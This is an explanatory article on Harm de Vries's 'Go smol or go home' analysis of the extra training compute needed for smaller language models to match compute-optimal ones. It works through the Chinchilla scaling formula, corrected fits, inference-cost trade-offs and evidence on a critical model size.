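# Harm de Vries's "Go smol or go home": how much extra training a smaller language model needs

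## What question did the post set out to answer?

*Go smol or go home* is an April 2023 blog post by Harm de Vries, a machine-learning researcher at the software company ServiceNow. De Vries wanted to know how much extra computation it takes to train a smaller language model until it predicts text as well as a larger one. He used a formula that the AI company DeepMind had published a year earlier to compare models with the size that reaches a given level of performance with the least computation. He calculated that a model half that size needs about 20% more computation to perform as well. He estimated that models smaller than about 30% of that size are impractical.

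### Size, data and the cost of training

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which a token averaged 4.3 characters. The model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. Training runs the model over a large amount of text, D tokens in total, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability.

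Researchers score the result by its loss, where lower is better. To compute it, they take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, flip the sign and average over the text. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

The cost of training depends on both N and D. Passing one token through the model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and gives the rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues used and that most later work has kept:

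C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Inference, which means using the finished model, needs only the forward pass. For the same model, that takes about 2 billion operations per token read or written. Once users have put 60 billion tokens through it, inference has taken as much computation as training. A model with half the parameters would need half as many operations per token and would fit on cheaper hardware. These are reasons to want the smaller model even if it takes more computation to train, and De Vries set out to calculate how much more.

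### What DeepMind measured

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a large model on little text and a small one on a lot. Until 2022 the usual guide was the work of Kaplan's team at OpenAI, who recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers roughly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

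Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with more than 400 training runs, using models from about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and training sets from 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. They also changed how they scheduled the step size by which training adjusts the parameters, which normally shrinks over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, while Hoffmann's team matched the schedule to the length of each run. A model measured halfway through a schedule performs worse than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point, and Hoffmann's team thought this had helped make the earlier advice favour larger models.

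They then estimated the best split of compute in three ways.

- They trained each of a family of model sizes for four different lengths, and at 1,500 levels of compute picked out whichever run had the lowest loss.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. The losses at each budget formed a valley, and the bottom of a fitted parabola gave the best size.
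- They fitted one formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs.

In the three estimates, the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, where Kaplan's team had found 0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

For Gopher's compute budget, this implied a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it beat Gopher on nearly every other test. However, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

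The third estimate is the one that matters for de Vries, because it yields a loss for any combination of size and data, including combinations nobody would choose on grounds of training cost. The formula, with the coefficients that DeepMind published, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Both penalties shrink slowly. Doubling the parameters reduces the parameter penalty by about 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the token penalty by about 18%.

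| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's extra parameters bought it about 0.03 of loss, and its shortage of text cost it about 0.09.

The three methods have similar exponents but can give quite different token counts. For a model of 10 billion parameters, the first gives about 205 billion tokens and the third about 410 billion. Anyone who uses the third method's formula, as de Vries did, therefore starts from an optimum with a smaller model and more training tokens than the first method would give for the same compute.

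### What "compute-optimal" leaves out

Many pairs of model size N and training tokens D give the same loss. The pair that needs the least training compute is the compute-optimal model for that loss. This definition doesn't account for use after training, so the optimum is the same whether a model answers one question or a billion a day.

Hoffmann's team counted the lower cost of running a smaller model among Chinchilla's advantages. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made the same point about Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens. They predicted that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would be optimal for PaLM's training compute, and more efficient for inference as well. But cheaper inference was a by-product of correcting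 models that were too large even when only training cost was considered. Going below the optimal size is different, because each further reduction increases the compute needed to train a model to the same performance. This is usually called overtraining, meaning training on more tokens than is compute-optimal for the model's size.

Developers had been doing some of this for years. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient, because of the hardware they had.

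In February 2023, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta published *LLaMA*, which presented four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. They argued that the Chinchilla study's objective "disregards the *inference* budget". For a given level of performance, they wrote, the fastest model to run is preferable, and a smaller model trained for longer will ultimately be cheaper to run. For example, the Chinchilla study recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but they found that their 7B model was still improving after 1 trillion. They also reported that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and that it could run on a single graphics processor.

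Under DeepMind's formula, a model of any size keeps improving as long as it gets new text, because the data penalty shrinks with every token but never reaches zero. The fact that LLaMA-7B had not levelled off therefore shows only that longer training still helped, not whether a somewhat larger model would have reached the same loss with much less compute.

### An argument about the right question

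Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind employee, often heard from companies training language models that they wanted a "Chinchilla-optimal" one. In *Large language models aren't trained enough* (2023), he argued that most of them were following an approach designed for a different goal. In his view, a research laboratory that wants the best result for its budget should care about training cost, but a company with a product will spend far more on inference than on training, so it should train a smaller model "well into the diminishing returns part of the loss curve".

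Timbers supported this with a rough estimate. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train and OpenAI charged $0.000008 per token, spending on inference would overtake spending on training after 625 billion tokens. He equated this to 20 billion responses of 300 tokens each, or 200 days of ChatGPT traffic at 100 million queries a day. The correct figures are about 2 billion responses and three weeks, so his error made his case look weaker. However, he also used the price OpenAI charged its customers, which need not be close to what a token cost the company.

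Timbers's estimate of how much extra training a smaller model needs is more of a problem. From Meta's published loss curves, he noted that the 65B LLaMA model reached a loss of 1.7 after 600 billion tokens and the 33B model after 800 billion, and he concluded that about 40% more training can make up for halving a model's size. But with half the parameters and a third more tokens, the 33B model used about a third less compute to reach that loss. At 600 billion tokens, the 65B model had been trained on only about nine tokens per parameter, against Chinchilla's twenty, so it was too large for its data. The comparison therefore can't show how much extra compute a smaller model needs when the larger one is already the right size.

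A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong made a different complaint, that Timbers was answering the wrong question. The commenter argued that people who worry about inference want the best model that fits the hardware they can afford to run, regardless of how many parameters it had when training ended. The way to get it may be to train a large model and then compress it by storing the parameters at lower precision (quantization), removing some of them (sparsification), or training a small model to imitate the large one (distillation). If the compute-optimal model reached a loss 10% lower than the overtrained small one, and quantization raised that loss by 1 or 2%, the commenter wrote, most of the gain would remain.

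Timbers had anticipated a similar objection. He answered that compression works on small models too, so a company should use a small model and compress it. Neither he nor the commenter had measurements. The commenter's 10% was a supposition, and Timbers assumed that a small model trained on a lot of text withstands compression as well as a large one does. The objection also applies to de Vries, who compared only uncompressed models. He calculated how much extra training it takes to make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller, but he didn't show whether that is the best way to do it.

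### How the post came about

De Vries had a practical stake in this argument because he was helping to run a project that had to choose a model size. He ran ServiceNow's research laboratory for large language models and, as Fierce Network reported, was also one of the two leaders of BigCode. BigCode is an open collaboration between ServiceNow and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, that aimed to build language models that write computer code. ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product* traces the project to conversations in Utrecht between de Vries and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. By the end of 2022, BigCode had released SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

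According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), discussions in BigCode's training working group inspired de Vries's analysis, which he shared on 13 April 2023. Three weeks later BigCode announced StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Hughes and colleagues report that the main training run used 320,256 processor-hours on a cluster of 512 processors, which is about 26 days. The run must therefore have started before the post appeared, so the analysis is very unlikely to have determined StarCoder's design.

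De Vries acknowledged that the trade-off was already known. He pointed readers to a similar plot from 2020, in which Kaplan and colleagues showed that models somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum need little extra compute. That plot used an older fit, which DeepMind's Chinchilla results had since superseded. De Vries redid the analysis with the Chinchilla formula for people who were already training past the optimum without knowing how much extra compute it took.

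De Vries and his BigCode co-lead, von Werra, then presented the finding in an invited talk at a workshop on deep learning for code at the ICLR machine-learning conference. The abstract of the talk, *BigCode* (de Vries and von Werra, 2023), lists the finding as one of three accomplishments, alongside the new 15B model and the project's data set, and describes it as "suggesting we haven't reached the limit of training smaller LLMs for longer".

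## How much extra training compute does a smaller model need, and when does it pay?

### From the loss formula to a curve

De Vries's calculation starts from the compute-optimal model. Call its size N₀ and its training tokens D₀. With a fixed compute budget, making this model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters shrink the size penalty A/N^α by about α per cent, and the missing tokens raise the data penalty B/D^β by about β per cent. At the optimum these two changes must cancel, because otherwise a slightly different split would give a lower loss:

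α × A/N₀^α = β × B/D₀^β

Now multiply the size by k_N (the size fraction) and the tokens by k_D (the token multiple), and require the loss to stay the same. E appears on both sides and drops out:

A/(k_N × N₀)^α + B/(k_D × D₀)^β = A/N₀^α + B/D₀^β

Divide everything by the data penalty B/D₀^β. The first equation fixes the ratio of the two penalties at β/α, so A and B disappear as well, which leaves

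k_D = [1 − (β/α) × (k_N^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β)

Training compute is proportional to size times tokens, so the compute overhead is k_N × k_D − 1. With the exponents that de Vries used, α = 0.336 and β = 0.283, it comes to:

| Size fraction | Token multiple | Compute overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.37 | 2.8% |
| 60% | 1.83 | 10% |
| 50% | 2.42 | 21% |
| 40% | 3.59 | 44% |
| 30% | 6.85 | 106% |
| 25% | 11.6 | 189% |

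Some of de Vries's own figures are slightly lower. He put the extra training compute at 20% for a model half the compute-optimal size and 188% for one a quarter of the optimal size. For a model at 30% of the optimal size, he rounded the figure to 100%.

The formula for k_D does not include the compute budget, and De Vries showed why in an appendix. As the budget C grows, the optimal model size N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the optimal number of tokens D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). N^α and D^β therefore both grow as C^(αβ/(α+β)), so the two penalties in the loss formula shrink at the same rate and their ratio stays constant. If the loss formula holds, halving the size of a 1-billion-parameter model requires the same percentage of extra training compute as halving a 100-billion-parameter one.

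The curve is nearly flat near the optimum because making the model slightly smaller and training it on more data raises the size penalty by about as much as it lowers the data penalty. For small reductions, the overhead grows roughly with the square of the reduction, so removing the first quarter of the parameters takes almost no extra compute. As the model shrinks further, each cut adds more to the size penalty, and longer training can make up for it only by reducing a data penalty that is already small.

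### The exponents de Vries used

Hoffmann and colleagues printed the exponents α and β to two decimal places, 0.34 and 0.28. The formula raises numbers in the billions to these powers, so the third decimal matters. An appendix to their paper lists a model of 10 billion parameters and 410 billion tokens as optimal for 2.46 × 10²² FLOP. For the same budget, the printed exponents give about 7.7 billion parameters and 529 billion tokens. De Vries suspected rounding and adjusted the exponents until the results fitted the appendix better. His values give 9.9 billion parameters and 416 billion tokens.

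He was right about the rounding. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments that DeepMind's team had left in its paper's source file. They calculated that rounding β to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens.

These three pairs of exponents give different optimal model sizes but nearly the same overhead curve, with an overhead of about 21% at half the optimal size. Correcting the fit changes the overhead more. The blog Educating Silicon recalculated de Vries's table with Besiroglu's refitted coefficients and got 26% at that size.

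### A budget of 10²³ FLOP

De Vries also listed model sizes and token counts for several compute budgets. For 10²³ FLOP, the compute-optimal model has 18.7 billion parameters and trains on 0.89 trillion tokens. The penalties in this table come from putting his figures back into the loss formula.

| Size fraction | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
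| 100% | 18.7 billion | 0.89 trillion | 0.144 | 0.171 | 2.00 | 1.00 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 9.4 billion | 2.15 trillion | 0.181 | 0.133 | 2.00 | 1.21 × 10²³ |
| 30% | 5.6 billion | 6.10 trillion | 0.215 | 0.099 | 2.00 | 2.06 × 10²³ |

Halving the model adds 0.037 to the size penalty, so the extra training has to reduce the data penalty by the same amount. With the original compute budget, the half-size model could train on only 1.78 trillion tokens. The 0.37 trillion tokens it needs beyond that are the overhead.

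Shrinking the model increases the text needed for training more than it increases the compute. At 30% of the optimal size, training takes about twice the compute but nearly seven times the text. Training also takes longer unless the developer can spread the work over more processors, and de Vries warned that long training runs for small models might be harder to split efficiently across a large cluster.

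### Where LLaMA-7B and SantaCoder fall

De Vries placed two existing models on his curve. Meta's LLaMA-7B has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which took 4.14 × 10²² FLOP. He calculated that the optimal model for that much compute would have 12.5 billion parameters and train on 550 billion tokens. To approximate LLaMA-7B, he chose a model 57% of that size, which would have 7.1 billion parameters and train on 1.09 trillion tokens. Its compute overhead is about 12%.

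BigCode's SantaCoder has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 236 billion tokens. The optimal model for the same compute would have 2.79 billion parameters and train on 93 billion tokens. De Vries found SantaCoder harder to match and chose 46% of the optimal model size, which gives 1.29 billion parameters and 258 billion tokens. The formula gives a compute overhead of about 28%.

Neither match could have been exact, because de Vries started from the optimal model with the same compute as the real one. Every smaller model on his curve needs more compute to reach that optimal model's loss. His stand-in for SantaCoder would take 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, while SantaCoder took 1.56 × 10²¹.

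To place a model exactly, compare it with the optimal model that has the same loss. First work out how far the model is from balance:

R = (α × A/N^α) / (β × B/D^β)

R is 1 for a compute-optimal model and greater than 1 for an overtrained one. Holding the total penalty fixed and redividing it in the optimal ratio then gives, with q = β/α,

k_N = [R × (1 + q) / (1 + R × q)]^(−1/α)

For LLaMA-7B, the size penalty is 0.201 and the data penalty is 0.165, so R is 1.45. The optimal model with the same predicted loss would have 11.9 billion parameters and train on 519 billion tokens, so LLaMA-7B's size fraction is 58% and its overhead is 12%. For SantaCoder, R is 1.78, so the size fraction is 45% and the overhead is 31%. De Vries's shortcut was close for both models, though it slightly underestimated SantaCoder's overhead.

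The coefficients are a larger source of error than the shortcut, because they were fitted to models trained on DeepMind's text, while SantaCoder was trained on code. When Hoffmann's team repeated part of their analysis on code from GitHub, the optimal model size grew with compute to the power 0.53, compared with 0.50 on web text. De Vries cautioned that other training data could change his results.

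### The earlier curve from OpenAI

Behind the 2020 plot by Kaplan and colleagues is a formula for the compute needed by a model of the wrong size, relative to the best size for the same loss:

k_N × [1 + (α_S/α_N) × (1 − k_N^(−α_N))]^(−1/α_S)

where α_N = 0.077 describes the benefit of more parameters and α_S = 0.76 the benefit of more training steps. They reported that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need at most 20% more compute. The formula bears this out, with 16% at the lower end and 20% at the upper. They also noted that a model 2.2 times the optimal size needs 45% fewer training steps and so can finish sooner.

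The older formula gives small models a much higher compute overhead than de Vries's does. At half the optimal size, the overhead is 39%, nearly twice his figure, and at about 29% of the optimal size, the required compute becomes infinite. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model of that size needs a little over twice the optimal compute. The Chinchilla formula predicts a larger benefit from extra training text, so it allows for smaller models.

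### When the savings exceed the overhead

De Vries gave only general advice on choosing a point on the curve. A developer who will never run the model should train the compute-optimal one, a developer who will run it occasionally should train a slightly smaller one, and a developer who will run it endlessly should make it as small as possible. For anyone who didn't need the smallest possible model, he suggested 40–60% of the compute-optimal size.

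Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, pointed out that he hadn't quantified the savings from inference. They took the loss as given and looked for the model with the lowest total compute over its lifetime:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (inference demand)

Inference demand is the total number of tokens, read and written, that the model will process in use. The team proved that no general formula gives the best size for a given demand, so they solved for it numerically. The reverse problem, finding the demand for which a given size is best, is easy. Making a model 1% smaller cuts inference compute by 1% and raises training compute by s per cent, where s is the steepness of the equal-loss curve, |d ln C / d ln N|. The best size is where the saving equals the cost:

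2 × N × (inference demand) = s × 6 × N × D

so

inference demand / D = 3 × s

Here D is the number of tokens the smaller model trains on. Differentiating de Vries's curve gives s = k_N^(−α) × k_D^β − 1, which is 0.62 at half size and 1.58 at 30% size. Half size is therefore best when users will run about 1.9 times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, and 30% size is best when they will run about 4.8 times as many.

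A smaller model starts to save compute well before it becomes the best choice. In the 10²³ FLOP example, the half-size model takes about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP more to train but saves 1.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token during inference, so the savings offset the extra training after 1.1 trillion tokens.

| Size fraction | Beats the compute-optimal model after | Is the best size at |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3 trillion tokens | 0.7 trillion tokens |
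| 50% | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.0 trillion tokens |
| 30% | 4.0 trillion tokens | 29 trillion tokens |

These results agree with the numerical solutions of Sardana and colleagues, who used de Vries's exponents. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects a demand of 1 trillion tokens. Their best model has 8.32 billion parameters, 64% of the compute-optimal size, and trains on 967 billion tokens. For that size, the rule above gives a ratio of demand to training tokens of 1.04, and theirs is 1.03. The smaller model takes about 7% more compute to train but saves 8.5% over its lifetime. In *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?*, Sardana, Portes and Doubov, from the same team, explain that with twice the demand, the developer should train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 times the data and would save 17%.

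Popular models easily reach this level of use. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products by May 2026, or more than 4 trillion an hour. That total covers many models, most of them probably larger than the ones in these examples. But according to the same announcement, more than 375 cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in a year. Serving one such customer with the half-size model in the table would save nearly enough compute in that year to offset the model's extra training compute.

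At the best size, s equals the ratio of inference compute to training compute. A model half the compute-optimal size is best when inference will take 62% as much compute as training, and a model 30% of the compute-optimal size is best when inference will take 1.6 times as much.

The calculation requires knowing the demand before training starts, and it assumes that demand doesn't depend on the model's size. Sardana's team acknowledged that a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster. That would strengthen the case for a small model.

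### From compute to dollars

An operation usually takes more processor time during inference than during training, and simply counting operations misses this difference. During training, processors work through many tokens in parallel and typically reach 40–60% of their peak speed. During inference, the model has to produce its answer one token at a time. The processors then spend most of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory, and their speed can fall to about 1% of the peak.

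Sardana's team therefore repeated the calculation in dollars. They assumed 50% utilisation for training and for reading prompts, and 1% for generating text. Each request had 70 tokens of input and 215 of output, in line with averages from real chatbot conversations. They also assumed inference would run on cheaper processors using 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed. At the rental prices they listed, an operation costs about 18 times as much when generating text as it does in training.

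| Quality to match | Inference demand | Best size by compute | Compute saved | Best size by cost | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 billion tokens | 0.63 billion (63%) | 9.1% | 0.33 billion (33%) | 50% |
| 7 billion | 200 billion tokens | 5.4 billion (77%) | 2.6% | 2.9 billion (41%) | 34% |
| 13 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 8.3 billion (64%) | 8.5% | 4.3 billion (33%) | 49% |
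| 30 billion | 5 trillion tokens | 16.4 billion (55%) | 16% | 8.6 billion (29%) | 58% |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 41.6 billion (59%) | 12% | 21.5 billion (31%) | 54% |

The table above corrects two misprinted sizes in the published tables. The paper gives 6.33 million where the other figures in the same row imply 633 million, and 430 billion where they imply 4.30 billion.

The cheapest models are close to de Vries's critical size of 30%, and one is below it. To match a 30-billion-parameter model at a demand of 5 trillion tokens, the cheapest choice is a model with 8.58 billion parameters trained on 12.1 trillion tokens. Training it takes more than twice the optimal compute, but the total cost falls from $10.8 million to $4.52 million. De Vries considered a 100% compute overhead roughly the point where shrinking a model stops being practical, but at these prices a developer should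 be willing to accept it.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 1% utilisation, which suits a service that handles few requests at a time. A busy service can process many requests together, which uses more of its processors' capacity. If utilisation during generation were 10% and everything else stayed the same, the best size in the 30-billion case would be about 15 billion parameters, close to the answer from counting compute alone.

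Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to speed. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that models of the same size can differ by up to 3.5 times in response time. A model has to run its layers one after another, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters.

### When a model gets several attempts

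Sardana's team counted the tokens a model processes but assumed one answer per question. Developers can also have a model answer the same question many times, and a smaller model can make more attempts for the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, took these repeated attempts into account when choosing model size. They set separate compute budgets for training and inference, so a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right.

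They fitted their formulas to the results of 106 models, with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, on eight sets of simple questions. One version predicted the loss and the other the share of questions solved. According to both versions, the best models are much smaller and trained for much longer than those the Chinchilla formula gives. The team then trained models of this kind, which did better than compute-optimal ones with the same inference budget.

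The benefit of extra attempts depends on being able to tell which answer is right. A program can be checked by running a set of tests, but there is usually no comparable check for an essay. When answers can be checked, the advantage of a small model can be larger than de Vries's curve and Sardana's totals imply, because the compute saved on each answer can go to more attempts, which raise the chance of solving the problem.

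## Is there a size below which a model cannot catch up?

De Vries defined the critical model size as the smallest size that can reach a given loss, and put it at about 30% of the optimal size. He wrote that shrinking a model further is "near-impossible", but he also told readers to treat the critical size as a region where they should expect diminishing returns rather than as a hard threshold.

These descriptions don't quite agree, and the claim could mean several things. It may refer to the extra compute a smaller model needs, which passes 100% at about 30% of the optimal size. It may mean that a small enough model can never reach the larger one's loss, however much data it trains on, as the Chinchilla formula implies. Or it may mean that a small model's loss eventually stops falling. A model can improve forever without catching up, so evidence that small models keep improving doesn't show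 that they can match larger ones.

### The smallest size the formula allows

Under the formula, a model with N parameters always has a loss above E + A/N^α, even with unlimited text. It can catch up with a compute-optimal model of size N₀ only if this floor is below that model's loss. The smallest possible size is where the two are equal:

A/N^α = A/N₀^α + B/D₀^β

At the optimum, the data penalty is α/β times the size penalty. The right-hand side is therefore (1 + α/β) × A/N₀^α, which gives the minimum size implied by the fit:

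k_N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

With de Vries's exponents this is 9.7%, about a third of his critical size. The cost climbs steeply between the two:

| Size fraction | Token multiple | Training compute, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.9 | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 26 | 5.3 times |
| 15% | 136 | 20 times |
| 12% | 1,550 | 190 times |

To match the compute-optimal model at 10²³ FLOP, a model 20% of its size (3.7 billion parameters) needs 24 trillion training tokens, and one 15% of its size (2.8 billion parameters) needs 121 trillion. The 15% case can fairly be called "near-impossible". A developer with enough text and money could still go below 30%.

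The minimum follows from the formula's shape, and nobody has measured it. Even the 30% point lies outside the data. In the same example, the model at that point trains on about 1,085 tokens per parameter, while the highest ratio in DeepMind's runs was 341, according to Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), who examined 24 published fits in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. De Vries warned that the fit didn't cover small models with long training.

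### The corrected Chinchilla fit

The exponents were also wrong by more than rounding. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of DeepMind's training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's size and compute from a point's position and its loss from the point's colour. They set aside five outliers with very little training text and fitted the same formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

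The main change is in the data exponent, from 0.285 to 0.366. Hoffmann's team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper reported such narrow confidence intervals. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

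At Chinchilla's scale, the original coefficients implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's choice to train Chinchilla on 20. The corrected coefficients give about 20.

The correction raises the compute overhead of small models on de Vries's curve. The overhead is 26% at half the optimal size, 100% at 34%, and 161% at 30%. The minimum size rises to 15% of the optimal size. Besiroglu's team gave each exponent a standard error of 0.02, and the minimum stays between 13% and 16% if either or both exponents shift by that much.

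The recalculated table from Educating Silicon lists 2.66 times the optimal compute for a model 30% of the optimal size, 15 times at 20%, and almost 600,000 times at 15%. These figures match exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37. Without the rounding, the figure at 15% falls to about 10,000. Near the minimum size, a change in the third decimal place of the exponents can therefore change the result by a factor of about 60.

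The blog then applied its table to Meta's Llama 3 70B. The model was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla ratio, so the blog took its token multiple to be about 10. It concluded that the model was about 27% of the compute-optimal size, had taken three times the optimal compute, and should match an optimal model with 260 billion parameters. But the token multiple compares the model's total training tokens with those of the optimal model that reaches the same loss. That optimal model is larger and trains on more text than an optimal 70-billion-parameter model would, so the multiple is below 10. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives 38% of the optimal size, 72% extra compute and an equivalent optimal model of about 186 billion parameters. Llama 3 70B was therefore still above de Vries's critical size.

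### Do small models stop improving?

Sardana and colleagues tested the critical size by training 47 models on web text and code, without repeating any data. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and training length.

| Parameters | Number of runs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12 | 10 to 10,000 |
| 367 million | 10 | 10 to 1,000 |
| 749 million | 9 | 10 to 500 |
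| 1.26 billion | 8 | 10 to 250 |
| 2.46 billion | 7 | 10 to 500 |
| 6.05 billion | 1 | 20 |

The loss kept falling at every model size. The smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens. Average scores on a large set of test questions rose too. The team wrote that it found "no evidence to support the critical size hypothesis", but said behaviour might change at still higher ratios of tokens to parameters.

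This is good evidence against a plateau, at least up to 1,000 tokens per parameter and for one very small model beyond that. As with LLaMA-7B, though, we can infer little about the overhead or the formula's minimum from continued improvement.

The Pythia models, an earlier family, had behaved differently. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) examined saved copies of these models, which had all trained on 300 billion tokens. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss fell, then rose again late in training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy peaked at 40.3% and ended at 38%. The team also fitted a scaling formula to the larger models and extrapolated it to the small ones, which finished about 8% worse than predicted.

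Godey and colleagues traced the problem to the model's last step, which turns an internal list of numbers into a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. If the list has too few numbers, or dimensions, the model can't represent every pattern of probabilities needed to model real text, a limitation called the softmax bottleneck. The team tested when this matters by restricting only the last step of larger, already trained models. Performance began to drop noticeably below about 1,000 dimensions, regardless of model size.

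The bottleneck can't fully explain the late decline, because Sardana's smallest model had only 768 dimensions and trained on five times as much text as Pythia without getting worse. The two projects used different data and training settings, and either could account for the different results. A limit of about 1,000 dimensions affects models with a few hundred million parameters, while Sardana's 6-billion-parameter model had 4,096 dimensions. A model at 30% of a large optimum is usually much wider than the limit, so the bottleneck is no reason to expect a critical size at a fixed fraction of the optimum.

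### Catching up with a larger model

A direct test would train a compute-optimal model, then train one about 30% as large until it reached the same loss. Sardana's team concluded that very small models can match larger Chinchilla-style ones, and its runs include a suitable pair, a 367-million-parameter model that is 29% of the size of a 1.26-billion-parameter one. According to the formula that the team fitted to all 47 runs, the smaller model needs roughly 740 tokens per parameter to match the larger one trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That is within the range the team trained, which suggests that a model this much smaller can catch up, using about three times the compute of the larger one. However, the team printed its exponents to two decimal places, and the rounding alone could move the estimate past 1,000 tokens per parameter.

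*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) tests whether small experiments can predict the loss of an overtrained model. The team trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. From five small runs, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five runs together.

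They also found that runs at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter were all roughly compute-optimal, which supports the flat part of de Vries's curve. If 20 is the optimum, a run at 80 uses a model just over half the optimal size, where the corrected formula gives an overhead of about 18%.

A 0.7% error in the predicted loss can produce a large error in the predicted overhead. In the 10²³ FLOP example, the half-size model has a loss of 2.00, of which the data penalty is only 0.133. If the real loss were 0.7% higher than predicted, the model would need about 50% more tokens to compensate. That would more than double the extra training compute that de Vries calculated. Gadre and colleagues' predictions are therefore accurate enough to confirm that overtraining works predictably, but not to distinguish an overhead of 20% from one of 60%.

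### Fits that include very long training

Sardana's team also refitted the Chinchilla formula several times, adding longer runs each time. With runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.08 for size and 0.13 for data. With all the runs, they were 0.18 and 0.24, and the fitted curves were flatter at high ratios of tokens to parameters. The team concluded that fits to ordinary runs overestimate how much very long training helps. For a model at 30% of the optimal size, the exponents from the first fit give an overhead of 19%, and those from the last give 52%.

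Even 52% is only half of de Vries's figure, so the warning about ordinary runs doesn't mean he was too optimistic. His exponents came from other models and text. None of the refits matched the 151-million-parameter model's long runs well, so the team suspected the formula itself was too rigid.

Later work on DeepMind's runs gives similar evidence. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) obtained nearly the same exponents as Besiroglu's team, but other statistical methods fitted the data better than the Chinchilla formula did. The formula assumes one data exponent for all model sizes. When the paper fitted a separate exponent for each size, most fell between 0.3 and 0.6.

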